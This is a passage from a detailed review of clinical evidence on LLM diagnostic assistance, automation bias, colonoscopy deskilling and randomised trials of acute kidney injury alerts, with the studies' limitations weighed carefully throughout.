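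The best-known earlier trial found almost no benefit. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians in general specialties written cases. All could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading LLM. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

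Goh and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Their trial may also have found a smaller benefit than REFINe because its control group could look things up, and because REFINe used a newer model and showed every physician a suggestion without requiring a prompt.

A later trial by some of the same researchers tested whether a better design would help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, point out where the two differed and criticise both. One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other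 saw it afterwards.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

These scores are shares of the points available for reasoning, diagnosis and next steps, so 85% doesn't mean that physicians diagnosed 85% of patients correctly. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI afterwards. That group's improvement is the difference between its scores before and after seeing the AI, so a second look at the case may account for a little of it.

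Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between either group and the AI alone. This doesn't establish that they were equally good, because the score for the AI alone is based on only 30 responses, five for each of six cases (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 preprint).

The design probably explains part of the better result. But Goh's trial and the later one tested separate groups of physicians, and in the later trial a facilitator also showed the physicians how to paste the whole case into the software. That alone might have removed much of the problem with prompts.

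When physicians answered first and then used AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by one point. Harm was therefore much more common than in REFINe, where only one answer was lost, although a one-point drop is often less serious than losing a diagnosis.

When asked for a second opinion in the trial, GPT-4 often repeated the physician's ideas, although its instructions told it to do its own analysis first. Its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled when it had seen her answer, compared with 3% when it had not. An AI that copies a physician's wrong diagnosis can't correct it, and its agreement may make her more confident in the mistake. REFINe avoided this problem because GPT-5's suggestions were fixed in advance.

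### Where AI helped more, and where it didn't help

The largest benefit among these trials came from Pakistan, where Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested LLM assistance among physicians. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, says the country's health system has too few specialists and very busy doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues report that physicians with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%.

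Bentegeac and colleagues note that the physicians had completed a course on using AI, and take the result as a sign that preparation matters. Preparation may well matter, but the trial is weak evidence for it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a preprint that appears to describe the same trial, reports on 60 physicians, all of whom had received AI training. A trial without an untrained group can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the LLM. The physicians' low score without AI could also explain the result, because it left more room to improve.

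Studies in other settings also found benefits from AI assistance. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that access to GPT-4o improved performance on written cases among 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of simulated consultations with AI and 65% without it. A simulated consultation is a harder test than a written case because it unfolds over time, but it is still a simulation.

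Radiologists seem to have benefited less. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI discriminated better than 78% of them, but giving them its results did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar attributes this to automation neglect, giving the AI's output less weight than it deserves, which corresponds to too low a *u* in the algebra above.

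The effect of AI help varied widely around that average. Help worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and an uncertain AI made radiologists worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to radiologists, who would see its opinion only when they were unsure. Jia and colleagues recommend a similar sorting of cases. Rajpurkar's approach could outperform both the radiologist and the AI without requiring anyone to judge every suggestion well, but only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy.

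### What the wider literature adds

These trials fit the analysis of 106 human-AI experiments that Emanuel and colleagues cite, in which adding a person helped only where people were better than the AI. This is because the AI's lead over the physician is *c* − *b*, so a large lead leaves few cases in which she can improve on the AI and many in which she can wrongly overrule it. When she is better than the AI, a little good judgment is enough for the pair to beat the AI, but it is harder for the pair to beat her alone.

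Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary of the review, LLMs outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Only 19 of the studies that used real-world data were randomised trials.

The 33% figure doesn't mean that people won the other 67% of comparisons, since some may have been ties. It also probably understates what current models can do, because a review of this size covers many models that developers have since replaced. The trend with realism is harder to dismiss. If LLMs do best on the most artificial tasks, their large lead on written cases is a poor guide to how they would compare with physicians in clinics.

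### What a written case leaves out

In a written case, somebody has already done much of the diagnostic work. The text might mention that a woman with failing kidneys takes a herbal slimming remedy. In a clinic, someone has to think to ask her about remedies, and she has to remember it and be willing to say so.

LLMs seem to be weaker in the early stage of diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test of 21 models on 29 written cases. Every model failed more than 80% of the time at listing the possible diagnoses, but less than 40% of the time at naming the final one. Arya Rao, who led the study, said the models struggle "at the open-ended start of a case", when there is little information.

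A small nephrology study suggests the same. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs nine kidney cases in stages, adding test results and then the effects of treatment. The models did best at summarising the patient and updating the diagnosis, and worst at listing possible diagnoses and planning treatment. When a patient with nephrotic syndrome, a condition in which the kidneys leak protein, suddenly developed a rare infection, the models did not adjust their treatment plans adequately. Scores differed only modestly between tasks, and the four nephrologists who scored the answers often disagreed, so the evidence is only suggestive.

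Written cases also distort each part of the inequality. The physician reads the same text as the AI, so she loses the advantage of having seen the patient, which makes *b* smaller than it would be in a clinic. Giving the AI complete and accurate information makes *c* larger, and so does denying physicians their usual reference books, as REFINe did. All three conditions favour the AI. But physicians in clinics are often tired and hurried, while those in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, so software could look better in practice than it does in trials.

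Journals also tend to publish unusual cases. Suppose an LLM recognises a rare kidney disease every time but also suggests it in 2% of patients who don't have it. This hardly matters in a collection of unusual cases. But among 1,000 ordinary patients, one of whom has the disease, the LLM would suggest it in about 21 and be wrong in 20 of them. A physician who accepted every suggestion would order many unnecessary tests, possibly including kidney biopsies, which can cause bleeding. Her ability to reject wrong suggestions would matter much more than in REFINe.

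Bentegeac and colleagues accept most of these limits. They say written cases can't justify replacing physicians with autonomous AI, and suggest using an LLM's output as a list of possibilities for a clinician to check. Their trial can't show that this checking would improve care either. It shows that GPT-5's suggestions helped physicians solve written cases, and that the physicians often failed to recognise a right answer when they saw it.

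### Trials with real patients

The largest study in live care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covers 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had access to AI Consult, an LLM tool that checks for possible errors during the visit and alerts the clinician only when it finds one. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

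This result is useful because the study involved real patients and busy clinicians. But OpenAI was a partner in the study. The tool also flags errors in documentation, so better notes may have made some of the care look better than it was. In the randomised trial from Kenya that Ranji cites, an LLM improved documentation without reducing treatment failures. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma also provide much of Kenya's primary care, and they may benefit more from an LLM than a nephrologist would.

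*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* used a better way of judging quality at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions. Health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice, but neither fact shows that the changes were improvements, so the examinations and laboratory tests were needed to check.

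These studies compare clinicians with and without AI, so they can't show whether a clinician with AI decides better than the AI alone. The Cedars-Sinai study comes closer, because its physicians could read the AI's recommendations. With real patients too, raters judged the physicians' choices optimal less often than the AI's. But the raters judged only recommendations, and nobody compared the recovery of patients treated by the AI alone with that of patients treated by physicians.

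A kidney clinic could measure much of this by recording, for each case, the nephrologist's diagnosis before she sees the AI's suggestion, the suggestion, her final diagnosis, and what a biopsy or the later course of the disease showed. From a few hundred such records, it could estimate *b*, *c*, *u* and *o* and see in which kinds of case her review improves the diagnosis.

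## Whether specialists catch the software's mistakes and keep their skills

The physicians in REFINe erred mostly by ignoring correct suggestions. But hospitals that require a physician to approve every output do so mainly to catch the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes physicians less likely to notice those mistakes.

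*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a nephrologist signs an overdose that the software drafted. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt her, as when a nephrologist overlooks a dangerous potassium result because no alert appeared.

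### How automation bias arises

One cause is anchoring. A physician who reads a suggested diagnosis before forming her own tends to look for findings that fit it and consider fewer alternatives.

Checking also takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can look at a flagged spot on a scan in seconds, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it.

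Finally, physicians become less vigilant when errors are rare. If software is wrong once in 50 cases, a physician will often see dozens of right answers in a row, and each one makes careful checking seem more like wasted effort. More reliable software can therefore be harder to supervise. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of a trial described below, adds that people may feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine.

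Some of the harm from wrong advice isn't specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy fell about equally whether researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI or to a human expert.

Clinicians can also err by rejecting correct advice, and they differ in which mistake they make. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting these less. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in another study, who relied little on AI.

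### When the advice is wrong on purpose

Automation bias first became a concern in aviation. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support still cites only a 2004 aeronautics article as evidence for the bias. Medical researchers have tested for it directly by giving clinicians wrong output.

In the best-known imaging experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

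| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and the software's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because readers who see many errors may become more suspicious.

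Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used real mistakes by a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the program's findings, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the program had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm.

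Without the program, the three inexperienced readers were certain that these vessels were normal in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

Three readers are too few to show that specialists are immune to the software's mistakes. But the difference from the mammography result is plausible, because the program had mistaken ordinary loops and branches of blood vessels for aneurysms, and a specialist can recognise such loops and branches on the scan. A BI-RADS rating is a matter of degree, so a reader may find nothing on the image that clearly shows a rating is wrong.

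Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the program's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. The endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule had the same legal incentive.

Errors of omission may be harder for a reviewer to avoid, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

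AI can improve results overall even if automation bias causes some errors. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Some readers may well have missed cancers because the AI did, but it helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the main randomised trial of wrong LLM advice, which ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious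 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the errors lowered physicians' reasoning scores by 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the score averages all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the LLM, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

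The trial is good evidence that an LLM can mislead trained physicians even when they choose whether to consult it. But it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

An experiment in London had a more reassuring result. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, then saw recommendations they thought came from an AI. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones.

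The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. Those with at least five years' intensive care experience stopped 83% and their juniors 79%, which isn't a significant difference. But the juniors asked for a second opinion much more often.

The conditions made errors easy to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers asked about stopping the recommendation every time. Physicians also knew the AI was untested in live care. They looked at the patient's chart or monitor no more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, so they may have just compared the recommendation with the dose they already had in mind. That would work less well for a dose that was only moderately wrong.

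The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since the best doses in sepsis are uncertain, but a high rate of catching unsafe recommendations is less impressive if physicians also reject many good ones.

### How many errors reach patients

Suppose software drafts 1,000 drug dose changes for kidney patients, 20 of them are wrong, and a nephrologist must approve each one. The number of errors that reach patients depends on her catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that she notices and corrects.

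| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 1 |
| 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |

Every fall of five percentage points in the share of errors that specialists catch lets one more error through. The hospital might not notice the fall, because specialists would still sign all 1,000 drafts.

Better software can even let more errors reach patients. If a new version cuts the errors from 20 to 10, but the nephrologist's catch rate drops from 80% to 50% because she so rarely sees one, five errors reach patients instead of four.

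At the rates from the intensive care experiment, she would stop about 17 of the 20 wrong drafts, but also 284 of the 980 right ones. Reworking that many orders would take a lot of time, so she would be under pressure to object less often, and she would probably then catch fewer of the wrong drafts. This supports Toro-Tobon and colleagues' doubts about relying on clinicians as a failsafe.

Some software failures are almost impossible to catch by looking at one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been using it routinely without recognising how badly it performed.

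### The Polish colonoscopy study

Physicians may also catch fewer of the software's mistakes because they lose the skill needed to check it. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through regular reliance on software. The most discussed evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Skill is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

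Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

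| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower than before.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without starting to use AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the study's examinations before AI arrived and 1,382 after. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried.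 Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, and didn't know the reason for more than a third of the examinations.

With AI on, detection was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before AI, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. A drop like this could occur if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the endoscopists had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it.

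The speed of the change is another reason for doubt. The study includes an average of about 39 AI-assisted examinations per endoscopist, though each probably did others that it left out. It would be surprising if so few examinations weakened an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss other effects of time by arguing that the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months, but this argument counts equally against deskilling.

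A change in attention seems more plausible than a loss of ability. Endoscopists who are used to a marker may search less actively when it is missing. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. If this is right, the effect might disappear quickly once endoscopists notice it.

The consequences for patients are also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). The study therefore justifies a proper trial, but it is weak evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling.

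### Replies and later evidence

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the decline as "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds growths, endoscopists may get less practice at finding them and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this is unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the software fails. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the study provides no evidence that the endoscopists improved at anything else.

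In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov noted that the study's main measure mostly excluded serrated growths, which look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues replied that deskilling might be more pronounced for these growths because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

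They had also suggested that trials might exaggerate AI's benefits. If using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, a trial in which the same people work both ways will make AI look better than it is. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by randomising whole facilities run by the US Veterans Health Administration. According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 facilities with the device and 97 without it. Adenoma detection rose among endoscopists at every skill level. This is strong evidence that AI helps while it is on, but the comparison can't show how well the same endoscopists would do if it were switched off.

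### Recording a judgment first

Software can't influence a physician's initial answer if she commits to it before seeing the software's, but she may still abandon it afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays answered before and after AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students).

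These figures show that answering first doesn't remove automation bias, but they can't show whether it reduces that bias. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first, but the researchers had not planted errors in that analysis. The stronger reason to have physicians record a judgment first is that the hospital could see how often they give up right answers and whether their unaided accuracy is declining.

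### Showing when the software may be wrong

According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch recommends displaying the probability of each output. The best test of a similar idea is the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

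This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but the traffic light did some of the checking itself. Its colour came from the average rating of three other LLMs, which could probably recognise many of the errors the researchers had planted. In practice, several LLMs may make the same mistake, and a green light would make a physician more confident in it. The trial also tested the two kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped.

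Explaining the software's reasoning is a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the intensive care experiment, physicians didn't look at the explanations any more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Training and unaided practice

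Participants in the Pakistani trial showed automation bias even after 20 hours of training. Because all of them had been trained, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without the training.

More specific warnings may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples first with an AI that consistently got one type wrong, and then without it. They tended to keep making the AI's mistakes, but less so if they had been warned that it could err. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends having clinicians practise on simulated cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. This would at least let a hospital measure how often clinicians catch the AI's errors, which is hard to do in live care.

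To counter deskilling, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same kind of practice for trainees, who may otherwise never learn to search for growths systematically.

Nobody in this exchange cites a trial of whether unaided practice preserves skills, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it does. After the AI arrived, the study's endoscopists still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time wasn't enough to prevent it. Structured practice with feedback on missed growths might work better, but a hospital would need to track unaided detection over time to find out.

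## Whether kidney alerts and prompts change care

A correct warning helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works. Nephrology is a good specialty for examining this because researchers have tested kidney alerts in randomised trials with thousands of patients.

To improve a patient's health, an alert must be correct, arrive early enough, reach someone who can act, and point to an effective action, and that person must then carry it out. For the woman taking ibuprofen after her hip operation, an alert would fail if her creatinine result was a laboratory error, if her kidneys were already badly damaged, if the message went to a physician who had gone off duty, if stopping ibuprofen made no difference, or if the physician closed the message without acting. If each of the five conditions were met 80% of the time, only about a third of alerts would help (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

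### Alerts that report acute kidney injury

Health systems adopted alerts for acute kidney injury before they had good evidence that the alerts worked. NHS England required them in all hospital laboratory systems in 2015, according to *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first randomised trial, which was published the same year and assigned 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania to an alert or usual care. The alert had no effect on a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death, or on how many kidney-harming drugs physicians prescribed.

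*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger trial with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a physician or other prescriber opened the chart of a patient with AKI, a pop-up reported the diagnosis, offered to add it to the patient's problem list, and linked to a set of blood tests, urine tests and scans. For patients in the comparison group, the software logged the alert but didn't display it.

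Clinicians changed their practice slightly. They recorded AKI for 70.0% of patients with the alert and 63.0% without it, and ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% and 34.8%. But the patients did no better:

| Outcome within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening AKI, dialysis or death, all six hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
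| The same, two non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

The alert reached a median of seven prescribers per patient, who could have acted on it. It seems to have failed to prompt action because it gave a diagnosis and suggested some low-risk tests but no treatment. It may also have come late, since creatinine rises only some time after the kidneys are injured.

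### The deaths in non-teaching hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died, compared with 33 of 386 in the usual care group. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Nobody has explained the extra deaths. According to Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Perry Wilson, who led the trial, wondered whether physicians had given too much fluid or been distracted, but said there was no "one clear culprit". The changes in care his team measured didn't appear to account for the extra deaths.

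The extra deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals may be due to chance. These hospitals had only 13% of the patients, and the researchers grouped hospitals into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the results. Seven extra deaths per 100 patients is also a lot for an alert that led to extra fluids for about four patients in 100 across the whole trial. However, the researchers had planned to look for differences between hospitals before the alerts began at either of these two, and the contrast with the teaching hospitals was strong (P=0.001). The result is best treated as a serious warning that needs checking.

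The team tried to check it. They asked to include the two hospitals in their next trial, but the ethics board refused.

These alerts did not control treatment, and the ethics boards that approved the 2021 trial had judged that they posed minimal risk. If the harm was real, even software that only displays a message needs testing where it will be used.

### Alerts that name a drug

In their next trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested alerts that gave physicians a more specific action to consider. The 5,060 patients had AKI and were taking at least one of three kinds of drug: anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, blood pressure drugs that block the renin-angiotensin system (a set of hormones that acts on the kidneys), or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. A pop-up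 showed the creatinine trend, listed the drugs with a link for cancelling them, and prompted prescribers to "consider clinical indication".

| Drug | Stopped within 24 hours, alert | Stopped within 24 hours, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% |
| Renin-angiotensin blockers | 71% | 62% |
| Proton pump inhibitors | 22% | 17% |

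The alert changed prescribing, but the trial did not show that it improved patient outcomes. AKI worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual care group (relative risk 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01). The confidence interval includes no effect, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

The alert fell short for different reasons with different drugs. Physicians were already stopping most of the painkillers, so the alert could add little. An autonomous rule like the one for the woman on ibuprofen would have changed treatment for at most about 21 in 100 patients, some of whom may have had good reasons to continue the drug.

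The alert had a clearer effect on the prescribing of renin-angiotensin blockers, but no apparent effect on patients. Experts disagree about whether stopping these drugs helps. The drugs reduce the kidneys' filtering but may also improve the kidneys' blood supply.

Patients taking proton pump inhibitors did better with the alert (27% had a bad outcome, against 31% without it), although it led only about five more in 100 to stop the drug. Stopping the drug could explain the whole difference only if it prevented a bad outcome in about four of those five patients, but only three in ten patients had a bad outcome at all. Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping the drug accounted for about 11% of the effect. The alert may have prompted other improvements in care, or the result may be due to chance, since this was one of several subgroups.

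### Fixed rules, sometimes described as AI

Cheungpasitporn, Athavale and colleagues (2026) call the drug alerts "AI-driven" in *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence*, which is misleading because the software was not trained on data. It checked whether creatinine had risen enough to meet the guideline definition of AKI and whether the patient had an active order for one of the drugs. The 2021 alert used almost the same creatinine rule.

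These trials therefore can't show whether a trained prediction model would identify the right patients. They are still relevant because a physician also has to act on a model's warning, and the available treatments are the same.

Non-randomised studies have been more favourable. In *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?*, fewer patients with AKI died in hospital after alerts began than before. But other aspects of care may have improved over the same period. If alerts also lead physicians to test creatinine more often, the hospital will find more mild cases, and the death rate among patients with AKI will fall even if the alerts save no lives.

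Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. They found no reduction in deaths with alerts, but acute kidney injury was less likely to get worse and patients received fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers afterwards.

### Advice from a specialist team

Physicians may have needed advice about each patient. Wilson and his colleagues suspected that clinicians did not know which tests and treatments to start early, according to Newswise's *Yale study explores kidney team impact on acute injury care*. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Aklilu, Menez and colleagues (2024) therefore had the software alert a physician and a pharmacist, who sent recommendations to the patient's own clinicians through the health record.

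One trial tested kidney care recommendations in 4,003 hospitalized adults at seven hospitals. Acute kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 19.8% of those whose clinicians received recommendations and 18.4% of those receiving usual care. Healio's *Kidney care recommendations not alerts increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024) reports that the recommendations increased testing and treatment. Clinicians followed only 33.8% of them.

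A trial in Nanjing had a similar result. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested an alert combined with a care bundle, a standard set of measures to protect the kidneys, in 2,208 patients. Physicians diagnosed AKI more often and took more steps to manage it, but patients' kidney function was no better.

### A trial of a trained prediction model

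All of these alerts fired only after creatinine rose, but a prediction model can warn earlier. Madami, Amaoge and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, describe a model trained on the records of 703,782 US veterans that predicted 55.8% of in-hospital AKI episodes up to 48 hours ahead. But they found little evidence from prospective studies that such models improve patients' health.

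In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first randomised trial to use a machine-learning score to trigger care for AKI. Their model calculated each patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results. They enrolled 180 patients at the University of Chicago who had a raised score but no AKI by the creatinine rule. They assigned half to an early consultation, in which a nephrologist examined the patient and spoke to the ward team within six hours.

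The model performed roughly as its developers expected. Of the 180 patients, 39% developed AKI within a week and 16% developed moderate or severe AKI. Early consultations didn't reduce AKI, which developed in 42% of patients who had one and 36% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to reliably detect a fall in moderate or severe AKI unless the consultations prevented more than half of cases.

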